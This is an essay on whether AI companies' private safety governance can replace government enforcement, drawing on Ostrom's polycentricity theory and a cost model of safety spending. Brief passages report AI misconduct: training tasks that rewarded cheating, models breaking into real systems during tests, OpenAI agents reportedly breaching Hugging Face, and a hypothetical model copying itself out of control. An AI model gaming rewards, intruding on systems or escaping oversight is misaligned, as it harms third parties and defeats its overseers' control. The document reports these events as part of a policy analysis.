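# Can AI companies' own safety efforts replace government enforcement?

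## What does it mean to say that AI safety is already governed polycentrically?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system behaves in ways its makers didn't intend. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, do most of the practical work. They test new models for dangerous capabilities, and several publish a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities they look for and what they will do if they find them. Outside evaluators check some of this work. Insurers, business customers, investors and rival companies have their own reasons to care about the results.

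People disagree about how much of AI safety governments should compel. Some writers hold that the private bodies around a developer already keep its conduct in check, or soon could, and that legal compulsion would add little and might do damage. Others expect a company racing its rivals to do too little to protect outsiders unless the law makes that expensive. Defenders of the private arrangement sometimes call it "polycentric", meaning that it has many centres. The word comes from the study of American local government, where it named a theory with fairly demanding conditions. The theory can support the argument about AI only to the extent that those conditions hold.

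### Many centres, most of them governments

Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) defended the way American metropolitan areas were governed, through many overlapping cities, counties and special districts. Reformers saw "too many governments and not enough government" and wanted to merge them into one large unit, which Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren called Gargantua. They proposed treating a metropolitan area instead as a polycentric political system, with many centres of decision-making that are formally independent of each other. To count as a system, the centres also had to take account of one another, by competing, by making contracts and cooperating, or by taking disputes to a body that could settle them. Whether a particular set of centres did this was an empirical question.

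Their best example was Lakewood, a city in Los Angeles County that incorporated in 1954. Lakewood bought services from the county instead of building its own departments, and other new cities followed. The county sold policing in units of one patrol car on continuous duty with its support staff. A city that disliked the county's offer could provide the service itself or, for some services, turn to a neighbouring city or a private contractor. Suppliers had to compete, while the city still decided what its residents would get. This part of the theory best supports private enforcement, because it shows that private suppliers can serve a public purpose.

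The same article argued that competition worked only where the effects of a service stayed inside the boundaries of the unit that paid for it. Smog crossed those boundaries. Pasadena suffered badly from it but could do little, since the city shared its air with a much larger basin. The counties took over the problem, and then increasingly the state of California did. A city that made its own factories clean up would put them at a disadvantage against factories next door, so each city excused its inaction by pointing to the others. Economists call smog an externality because it harms people who took no part in the decision that caused it. For such cases, Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren wanted an authority large enough to include everyone affected, with sanctions if necessary. The standard worry about AI companies in a race is similar, in that a developer that takes more precautions may fall behind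 its competitors, so each developer points to the others to excuse its own inaction.

Eleven years later Vincent Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, complained that readers had mistaken the idea for a "market model". He rejected the label because economic theory itself predicts that markets will fail when they try to sell public goods to individual buyers. The three had used "political" to mean "governmental", and the centres they had in mind were mostly public bodies. Ostrom also conceded that the earlier article had said too little about the general rules within which the centres adjust to one another. He now took this element from Michael Polanyi, the scientist and philosopher to whom he traced the term. Ostrom wrote that laws never enforce themselves, so somebody must be able to impose sanctions. Even an ordinary market depends on courts that uphold property and contracts.

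In Ostrom's account, a polycentric system can include the state without being run by it, and no single office holds a final monopoly of legitimate force. He welcomed people organising their own justice, as when traders, professional societies and even organised criminals set up private arbitration where it costs less than the official courts. He thought the efficiency of a polycentric system depended on whether the size of each unit matched the reach of the effects it dealt with, whether the units cooperated when all stood to gain, and whether they had somewhere to take their conflicts.

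### Elinor Ostrom's eight principles

Elinor Ostrom, Vincent's wife and colleague, shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for work on common-pool resources such as fisheries, forests and groundwater basins. Whatever one user takes from such a resource is gone for the others, and it is hard to keep anyone out. Ostrom and her colleagues collected many cases in which users had managed a resource by themselves, though many economists had assumed they would ruin it unless an outside authority stepped in. In one comparison of irrigation systems, 18 of the 25 run by farmers performed well, a larger share than of those run by governments.

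She tried at first to find the particular rules that made for success and gave up, because they varied so much from place to place. What the long-lived arrangements shared was more general. She called the shared features design principles:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where the resource ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more also contribute more.
3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
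4. Those who monitor the users and the resource are users themselves, or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start very low and rise for people who offend repeatedly.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
7. The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource forms part of something larger, local bodies sit inside larger ones.

Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed more than 100 studies that had tested the principles and found that about two-thirds supported them. The seventh principle explicitly refers to government, and the eighth often involves government in practice.

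How well this carries over to frontier AI is uncertain. Ostrom found that groups of strangers who could not communicate or develop norms and sanctions failed much as the pessimists predicted. Frontier developers are few and watch one another closely, which favours self-organisation. But a fisher who takes too much reduces his own future catch, whereas a developer that releases a dangerous model may hurt people who never used it. Those people have no say in the developer's rules and cannot inspect its work, so the third and fourth principles are not met for them. The Conversation's *Companies’ self-regulation doesn’t have to be bad for the public* applies the Ostroms' work to companies in a suitably modest way, as a help in judging when they can regulate themselves and when a government should step in.

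### Private rules and public force

In private governance, firms, associations, auditors or insurers supply the rules, monitoring and penalties instead of public bodies. Hemphill and Longstreet, in the 2023 policy paper *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk*, class it as "soft law", their term for instruments that create expectations but can't be directly enforced like a statute. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, points out in Hyperdimensional's *On Private Governance* that governing something requires not only writing rules but also enforcing them, settling disputes about what they require, and holding violators to account.

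Self-regulation is the kind of private governance in which companies write their own rules and often judge their own compliance. A developer's safety framework is an example. An insurer's refusal to cover a careless developer is private governance but not self-regulation. Insurers are themselves heavily regulated, so a private penalty can rest on a good deal of public law.

State coercion covers every requirement backed by a legal penalty, from mild to strict. Disclosure duties are among the mildest. A developer may have to publish its safety policy or report an accident, and it faces a penalty for staying silent or making false statements, but it still decides what to build and release. Liability also leaves that decision to the developer, but makes it pay damages if a court holds it responsible for harm. Licensing requires the developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model,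 and an official can refuse. Bans are stricter still. Hemphill and Longstreet describe a longer scale that runs from pure market forces to outright government ownership, with several mixtures of self-regulation and public oversight in between.

Much of the argument over "regulation" is confused because one side is thinking of licences and the other of disclosure. Liability depends on government too, because government runs the courts that hear the lawsuits. People who say the threat of lawsuits will discipline developers without any help from government overlook this.

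### The case for private ordering

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, makes the most direct case for this approach, which it calls private ordering. It argues first that AI models differ so widely in what they are for and how they work that one federal rulebook, or fifty state ones, will fit many of them badly. It adds that developers and users know more about each application than regulators do, and can change a rule as soon as they learn it is wrong.

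When several organisations sell assurance about the safety of models, competition gives each an incentive to do it well. One whose seal proved worthless would lose its reputation and then its income, as developers and users moved to a more reliable competitor. A legislature that passes a poor rule faces much weaker pressure. Competing rule-makers are also harder for a large company to bend to its own advantage than a single regulator would be, according to R Street, which considers this danger, known as regulatory capture, acute in AI.

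R Street's third point is that public regulation crowds out private governance. It asserts this more than it demonstrates, but the mechanism is easy to picture. A company that must meet a statutory standard anyway has less reason to pay for a private one, so the private standards body never grows large enough to show that it works.

In The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Private AI Governance*, Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas, argues from the American constitution. He objects to state AI laws that in effect bind people in other states, who can neither vote out the legislators nor escape by moving. Users can leave a company, he argues, so they "vote with their dollar" for providers whose rules work, and bad providers lose business. He also thinks companies learn faster than states. A small start-up may have more users than Wyoming has residents, it collects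 data on every change it makes, and it can revise a policy without the months of formal notice and comment that bind an agency. States often fail to review their laws and leave obsolete ones on the books.

R Street and Frazier both dislike the patchwork of state AI laws, but Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren defended overlapping, untidy public authority, which complicates any appeal to the Ostroms for support. Frazier can respond with his complaint about laws that reach across borders, since the three scholars wanted the authority that makes a decision to match the public that feels its effects. But the same test applies to companies, whose models can harm bystanders who were never customers and so can't respond by leaving the provider, as users can.

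Hemphill and Longstreet argue that technology changes faster than law, while industry codes and standards can keep up with it and cross national borders. They compared the published AI principles of Google, Meta, Microsoft and two business associations and found safety and reliability in all five, which shows agreement only in wording. They acknowledge that soft law lacks effective enforcement, so it works only where someone has arranged the incentives.

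Ball's reason is that nobody yet knows how to measure the safety or reliability of AI systems well, so the first rules will probably be wrong. A government can imprison people and seize their property, so its rules should be predictable and slow to change. Private bodies have no such powers and are freer to experiment.

These defenders mostly want less than their arguments might suggest. Frazier calls the need for a strong market an "admittedly large caveat", admits that companies may hide what they learn, and recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which a company may sell a new product under lighter rules if it shares more information with the government. Hemphill and Longstreet want Congress to endorse a set of principles and public bodies to push companies to regulate themselves. Ball wants America to rely on private governance at least as much as on law "for now", with transparency rules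 and public oversight of the private bodies. R Street comes closest to asking for private ordering instead of regulation, but says only that this "may be" the best option.

### One slogan, three claims

People who say that AI safety is already governed polycentrically, and that governments therefore need not compel it, are claiming that a private enforcement system exists, that it is sufficient, and that it works better than state enforcement realistically would. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

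Showing that AI safety is already governed polycentrically takes more than a list of organisations. R Street names two voluntary standard-setters, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, and points to insurers with new AI products. But enforcement also requires someone to check whether standards are met and a penalty for violating them. By the 1961 test, the centres must also respond to one another. It would be good evidence if a worrying evaluation delayed a release, raised a developer's insurance premium or lost it a contract. It would be evidence against the claim if findings circulated without consequence, or if every penalty traced back to a court or a regulator. R Street also fears that regulation will undermine private mechanisms "before they can be fully scaled", which is in tension with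 the claim that the system already exists.

Whether companies' own safety efforts are sufficient depends on how much safety is required, and the people who bear the risk may answer that differently from the people who sell the product. The best test is how developers act when a precaution would reduce their profits or their lead over a rival. If they drop their own commitments at such moments and lose nothing, the claim that their efforts are sufficient becomes doubtful. Serious harm to outsiders that no insurer, customer or auditor had any reason to prevent would also count against it. A record without accidents is weaker evidence than it seems, because a rare disaster may simply not have happened yet, and because companies may be behaving well to head off legislation. One bad incident would not refute the claim either, since heavily regulated industries also have accidents.

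Private governance may also act too late. Anton Leicht, a policy researcher, argues in The Dispatch's *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* that it mostly acts after the damage is done, and that only a government can step in beforehand. He adds that developers who believe their next model will change history will not worry much about a lawsuit. He slightly overstates the first point, since a contract could give an outside evaluator the right to block a release. But if the developer broke the contract, the evaluator would have to go to court. R Street offers credit-rating agencies as a model of private governance, but Leicht points out that they gave good ratings to highly risky loans before the 2008 crash, and that the hard questions came afterwards.

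Most of the material from R Street, Frazier and Ball bears on the comparative claim. Slow agencies, thin expertise and capture are reasons to expect little of the state, but they do not show that private enforcement works. A fair test compares real private bodies with real public ones, using cases from other industries. The claim would be weaker if state-backed enforcement had reduced harm at a tolerable cost where private efforts had failed. It would also be weaker if a light legal duty strengthened private checking instead of crowding it out, for instance because insurers and customers can act on what a developer has to disclose.

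Either claim can also be true without the other. Private enforcement might fall well short of what the public needs and still work better than a clumsy licensing agency. It might be adequate and still work less well than the same private bodies backed by a disclosure law. To conclude that governments need not compel anything, one has to show either that private enforcement is sufficient or that it works better than every available degree of government coercion, including coercion combined with private enforcement. An argument against licensing alone does not rule out disclosure duties or liability.

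## Who enforces AI safety privately today, and do they form a system?

Private enforcers need a rule to check a developer against. For the most dangerous capabilities, that rule is usually the developer's own safety framework.

### From threshold to release

A framework uses if-then reasoning. The company describes a route by which a model could help cause a disaster, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of skill at which that route becomes realistic. OpenAI has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" if it gives someone with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what that person could have done with the tools of 2021. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

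The next step is to test the model. Biologists may write questions for it, or the company may measure how much further novices get with the model than without it. The testers have to draw out everything the model can do, because a dangerous model can score below the threshold if they don't try hard enough.

A model that crosses the threshold needs safeguards. Some protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against theft. Others limit who may use the model and what it will help with. OpenAI's framework bars the company from deploying a "High" model until the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and requires them for a "Critical" model even during development. Meta's framework commits the company to stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. The company developing the model usually sets the threshold, arranges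 the test, judges the safeguards and decides on the release.

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, checked twelve companies' frameworks for nine common elements. All twelve included safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy, so every company kept the right to rewrite its policy. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, eight gave conditions for halting development, and seven committed to testing for a model's full capabilities. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 had all nine elements. The wording also varied. For example, xAI's framework describes procedures that the company "may utilize".

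METR recorded only whether an element was present, which is weak evidence of its quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks and calculated that a company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would score 54%, three times the median. The percentages depend on the scoring scheme, but the gap suggests that most companies could do much better with methods a competitor already uses. The same assessment found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. This is a particular problem for private enforcement, because auditors and customers can hardly punish a breach they can't identify.

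### From one company to twelve

METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined them later. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three frameworks. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* named six that had not: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu in China, Mistral in France, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Inflection in the United States. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on devices.

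Twelve out of twenty is a respectable result for a promise with no penalty, especially since the twelve include the largest American developers. It supports the view that companies can spread a safety practice among themselves faster than a legislature would.

The framework changes of 2026 are harder to credit to voluntary action. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its framework with version 3.0 in February and reached version 3.4 later that year. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that by July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, thought the frameworks still had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits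 or a clear statement of who decides.

One of the legal duties comes from SB 53, a California law of September 2025 that requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The law largely adopted what companies were already doing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, international and voluntary rules, found that modest state bills which mirrored industry practice became law while more ambitious ones failed. Because large developers in California must now publish a framework by law, METR's count of twelve is close to the last that measures voluntary publication.

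### What each centre can see, demand and withhold

A developer's internal safety team sees the most, including unreleased models and failed tests. It can demand further tests and advise against a release. But it works for the managers who want to release the model, so it can withhold approval only as far as they let it. A board of directors can overrule the managers if it hears of the problem. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, set deadlines in December 2026 under an accord with the Trump administration. They agreed to form an internal monitoring team and hire an external auditor by the end of that month, and to aim for an independent board committee to meet by the end of January 2027. The White House helped arrange these checks, so they are not a purely private achievement.

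Other employees know much of what the safety team knows. They can refuse to work on a project, resign, or tell the public or the authorities what they know. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, sees a run of prominent resignations over safety as a sign that competitive pressure is overriding safety concerns. A resignation deprives the company of a skilled employee and causes some embarrassment, but it also removes someone who would have objected to the next release. Speaking out is safer where the law protects it, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists protections for whistleblowers inside AI companies among the main provisions of SB 53.

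Outside evaluators see only what the developer shows them. They can ask for more time or deeper access, and they can decline to vouch for the model if the developer refuses. But the developer chooses and pays them, so it is uncertain how firmly they will stand up to it.

Business customers watch AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, at work in their own systems, and can insist on controls before they buy. The Paypers' *ServiceNow launches AI governance alliance with Stripe* describes an example. In November 2026, ServiceNow, which sells software for running large organisations, formed an alliance with eleven founding members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. Ready-made products for its control platform must pass ServiceNow's certification before it lists them. Okta, which manages digital identities, contributes a kill switch that refuses new access requests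 from an agent that exceeds its intended scope.

This is probably the clearest case of private enforcement in AI. It works quickly, and sellers can lose access to buyers. It also closely follows buyers' interests, so it addresses leaks, misbehaving agents and runaway bills. A company that buys an AI agent to process invoices has little reason to ask whether the underlying model could help a stranger make a weapon.

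Cloud providers could withhold the computing power that a developer needs to train and run its models, which is about as strong a penalty as any private body has. But the largest providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also build their own models. They would lose a big customer by cutting off a developer, and others might suspect them of trying to hurt a competitor. Investors could withhold money, but Thomas argues that they mostly discourage caution, because a company that spends longer on safety releases later, loses customers and may then fail to raise the money for its next model. Insurers may have better reasons to demand caution, if they are willing to cover such risks at all.

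Rival laboratories understand the technology better than any other outsider. They can test each other's released models and publicise what they find, but cannot demand access to unreleased ones. They also have a motive to exaggerate a competitor's faults, or to keep quiet about faults they share.

The people who know most about a dangerous model depend on its developer for their jobs or their access. The companies that could hurt the developer financially know much less about the model, and most of them profit when the developer grows.

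### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing the industry has to a common institution. It is a nonprofit established in 2023, and its members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, its members fund it through fees and their representatives sit on its board.

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses, such as jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards; threats, such as attempts to break into a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that recipients may use the information only for safety and security. This restriction makes it less risky for a company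 to admit a weakness to its competitors. The Forum also designed the exchange to comply with antitrust law, which limits what competitors may agree among themselves. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved their protections as a result. These are the Forum's own claims and it gives no detailed cases, but they are plausible because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others.

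None of this amounts to enforcement. The Forum describes no duty to act on a warning and no penalty for ignoring one. It wants to keep the exchange separate from compulsory incident reports to government, because companies will share less if sharing exposes them to regulators. The reasoning is sound, but it makes the Forum a poor candidate for policing its members, who might stop sharing information if the Forum could fine them for it. Thomas calls the Forum a "proto-SRO", an early form of self-regulatory organisation. Such industry bodies make binding rules for their members under government supervision, but the Forum lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight.

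Three of its members now want a stronger body. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. It is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the companies modelled it on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokers, and had at first wanted federal oversight. The new body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The plans did not yet cover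 enforcement.

According to 李's Chinese summary of the same reporting, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, the new body would also spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises. That could make the frameworks less vague. But the planners had not decided whether the body would test models itself or who would have to join. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes set up new institutions just to respond to public worry.

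### When one company's precautions fail

Frameworks mostly govern what a company does before it releases a model. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that they offer much less when prevention fails and several organisations have to respond together. Suppose that a model copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself, or that a cyberattack disables the safety procedures in biological laboratories. The developer's framework might require it to pause a release, but cloud providers, hospitals, governments and rival developers would also have to act, and they might not have discussed who does what before the emergency.

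Mengesha attributes this to incentives. Preparing for a joint response takes staff and money, and a plan with firm triggers limits what a company's managers can do later. The benefits go to everyone, so each company would rather leave the work to others. Uncertainty makes cooperation even harder. In experiments modelled on climate change, players had to contribute to a common fund to avert a disaster. When they did not know how much would be enough, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed. Similarly, AI developers don't agree on where the dangerous thresholds lie.

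The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would compare the plans and look for gaps. A company might have to post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when the conditions in its own plan were met.

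Mengesha thinks transparency might improve coordination considerably without legally binding commitments, which defenders of private governance can welcome. But a public authority would maintain the registry, and only a state can offer some of the rewards for a good plan, such as lighter regulation or eligibility for government contracts. The argument is also mostly theoretical, based on comparisons with nuclear safety and pandemic planning and on a reading of the frameworks rather than a study of how companies behaved in an emergency. The Forum's exchange of warnings already closes a small part of the gap.

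According to the paper, Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same capability threshold without them. This is an example of private centres taking account of one another, which is how Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren defined a system in 1961. In this case, though, it allows one company to weaken its safeguards because another was careless.

### The arrangement against Ostrom's principles

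Elinor Ostrom's eight design principles give a fair idea of what the private arrangement has and lacks, though a group doesn't have to satisfy all of them.

| Principle | Private AI governance in late 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | The Forum has membership criteria, but a developer can stay out and lose little | Partly |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Each developer fits its framework to its own models | Largely |
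| A voice for those affected | Developers write the frameworks, and members' representatives run the Forum | Not for the public |
| Accountable monitoring | Staff and evaluators look inside, but answer to the developer or need its permission | Partly |
| Graduated sanctions | Customers can refuse a product; the Forum describes no penalties | Barely |
| Quick dispute resolution | No common body rules on whether a developer broke its framework | No |
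| Recognition by government | SB 53 leaves developers to write their own frameworks | Yes, in California |
| Local bodies inside larger ones | The Seoul promises and the Forum link developers loosely, without authority over them | Weakly |

The most damaging gap in private enforcement is the lack of moderate sanctions. A frontier developer that skips a test can expect some criticism, and a cloud provider could in theory shut it down, but there are few penalties in between. Nobody is likely to shut a developer down for an ordinary lapse.

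Half a dozen companies whose staff meet regularly don't seem to need a schedule of fines to deter them from harming one another, such as by leaving a shared weakness unrepaired, because reputation counts for a lot in so small a group. Reputation protects outsiders less well. According to 李, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models, during a safety test in 2026. OpenAI wrote its own framework, which gave Hugging Face no say in how OpenAI ran such tests.

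The private centres are therefore connected, in that they copy one another's rules, exchange warnings and adjust to what their rivals do. These connections work better for learning than for enforcement, because a bad finding at one centre seldom obliges another to act.

### Developers outside the arrangement

In November 2026 ten AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security, a declaration promoted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. They promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign (BetaKit, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration had no means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

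The memberships only partly overlap. Google and Meta belong to the Forum but did not sign the Paris Call, while Mistral and Cohere signed the Paris Call but do not belong to the Forum. xAI has published a framework but remains outside the Forum. This arrangement looks polycentric, and a company that dislikes one set of promises can still work under another. But a developer can also choose the promises that constrain it least, or make none.

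Foreign laboratories have even less reason to care what the Forum thinks of them. The three Chinese companies on METR's list made the Seoul promise but had not published a framework a year and a half later. Their customers and investors may never have asked for one.

Openly released models are even harder to control. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies or shut them down. Protection against theft, which METR found in eleven of the twelve frameworks, doesn't help when the developer gives the weights away. If open models trail the best closed ones by a few months, a company that withholds a dangerous capability delays its spread by about that long. That delay can be valuable if, for example, defenders use it to repair vulnerable software, but it is much less than the frameworks seem to offer.

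The Forum could in principle admit companies that release open models. For membership, it counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months, so an open model a few months behind the leaders might well qualify. Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* also asks for a record of safety work and a willingness to contribute, and a company that sees no need for either can choose not to apply. 李 reports that planners of the planned Standards Authority expected to leave Meta and many open-model developers out of the first round of assessments, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some in the industry fear instead that the big closed developers will write standards that shut out open competitors.

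National governments cannot easily fix this either. An American law could not make a laboratory in Beijing keep its weights private, so open foreign models are a weak argument for replacing private enforcement with national law. A much stronger argument is that the law could bind domestic companies such as xAI, which the Forum cannot bind unless they join.

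## How much safety will a company pay for if nobody compels it?

A developer that has joined no forum and signed no declaration still has reasons to avoid a disaster. An accident could drive away its customers, bring lawsuits and sink its share price. Defenders of private governance are right to count on these reasons, but they give the company a motive to prevent only the harm it would itself pay for. Precautions also take time that a rival can use to get ahead.

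### What Anthropic has spent

Much of the recent evidence on safety spending comes from Anthropic, which had to publish a prospectus before listing its shares in November 2026. This evidence probably makes the industry look more committed to safety than it is, because Anthropic presents itself as the careful developer and has more to lose than other developers by looking careless.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes work that in large part began in April. That month the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic also spent about a month repairing the tasks on which its models train by trial and error, because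 some rewarded cheating. In July it found that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, and then paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks.

At the end of November Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January, was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company held back the general release of new advanced models, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delays costly. In October Anthropic's prospectus had disclosed a training delay of more than a month, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of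 IPO*. This is probably the same delay as the one announced in November.

AI companies have held back models before. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the model was. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, he later wrote that the company had held back another model, Mythos, from February to June 2026 and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its own researchers raised concerns.

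The staff moves are small for a company of Anthropic's size. It had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so 150 engineers would be just under 3% of them. If each costs $1 million a year, which is a guess, three months of their work comes to less than $40 million. Delay may well be the bigger expense. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or nearly $8 billion every six weeks. If a six-week delay eventually loses the company even 1% of that, the delay costs about twice as much as the engineers.

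None of this shows how much Anthropic spends on safety. Its August post doesn't give the cost of the work or the share of its computing power that went to safety. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* cites a total from the prospectus of $8.95 billion for computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, but that total doesn't show how much went to testing models or building safeguards. The number of people moved is also hard to judge without knowing how many already did this work.

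Outsiders can't easily check the delays either. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the training start. It still accepts that the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Securities law is therefore part of the reason to trust the disclosure.

A company has good commercial reasons for some of this spending. Anthropic delayed its next model partly to protect the model's weights and its own trade secrets from theft, and the engineers it moved in April worked on things that paying customers want. Anthropic also wanted time to improve alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour fits human intentions. More of the benefit from alignment goes to people outside the company, and it is harder to see who would pay for it.

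### One company's choice

A company that cares only about profit will spend on safety until another dollar saves it less than a dollar. A small model can show how much risk remains at that point. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody knows the true ones.

Suppose that the chance of a disaster is p₀ if the company spends nothing on safety. Spending an amount s lowers the chance to p₀·exp(−s/k). Here k measures how expensive safety is, in that each additional k dollars removes about 63% of whatever risk is left. If a disaster would cost the company L, it wants to make this sum as small as possible:

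s + p₀·exp(−s/k)·L

The first part is what the company spends and the rest is the loss it should expect. One more dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by (p₀·L/k)·exp(−s/k) dollars. The company stops when this saving has fallen to exactly one dollar, which gives:

best spending = k·ln(p₀·L/k)

remaining risk = k/L

This holds if p₀·L is greater than k. Otherwise even the first dollar saves the company less than a dollar, and it spends nothing.

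If the starting risk is 1% and k is $50 million, a company that would lose $50 billion in a disaster spends about $115 million on safety, which leaves a risk of 0.1%. If the disaster would cost everyone together $5 trillion, a company that counted the whole loss would spend about $345 million and reduce the risk to 0.001%.

The public would benefit greatly from the extra $230 million in spending, which would cut the expected harm from $5 billion to $50 million. But the company itself would save slightly less than $50 million, so even careful, well-informed managers could refuse to spend it.

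Spending in the two cases differs by only a factor of three, but the remaining risk differs by a factor of a hundred. A company can therefore have a respectable-looking safety budget and still leave most of the avoidable risk in place. Even if companies published their safety budgets in full, readers would learn less from them about the remaining risk than they might hope.

The gap grows when safety is more expensive. If k is $500 million, the company that stands to lose $50 billion spends nothing, while the public would want it to spend about $2.3 billion. This possibility deserves some weight because Anthropic warns, in a prospectus passage quoted in Mint's *Anthropic warns of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’*, that using AI to speed up its own research may improve its models' capabilities faster than it can develop safeguards.

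The model assumes the company knows the odds. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that the safety of these systems is hard to measure, even for people who understand them, so an overconfident company may spend too little even by its own standards. They also think it implausible that companies care only about profit. Founders and employees don't want to hurt people, which in the model makes L larger than the financial loss. Askell and colleagues use the purely selfish company as a worst case, and warn that treating companies as selfish can help make them so.

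### Losses larger than the company

A company can't lose more than it has. If it causes more damage than it can pay for, its shareholders lose their shares and some victims go unpaid. Economists call such a company judgment-proof because it can't pay a court judgment for the full damage. If a company is worth less than $5 trillion, its owners lose no more money in a disaster that costs the world $50 trillion than in one that costs $5 trillion. For this reason, Askell and colleagues expect companies to give too little weight to catastrophes.

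The same illustrative numbers, with a starting risk of 1% and a k of $50 million, show how much the worth of the company matters:

| Loss that the company counts | Best spending | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | Nothing | 1% |
| $50 billion | $115 million | 0.1% |
| $1.3 trillion | $278 million | 0.004% |
| $5 trillion, the whole social loss | $345 million | 0.001% |

The $1.3 trillion row roughly matches Anthropic's market value at the end of November, according to Scripps News. This is the best case for relying on self-interest, because a company worth that much has a lot to lose and leaves only about four times as much risk as the public would want. But the owners would count the full $1.3 trillion only if a disaster would wipe out the whole company. A small developer that releases a powerful model for free is closer to the first row, and the risk it creates may be just as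 large.

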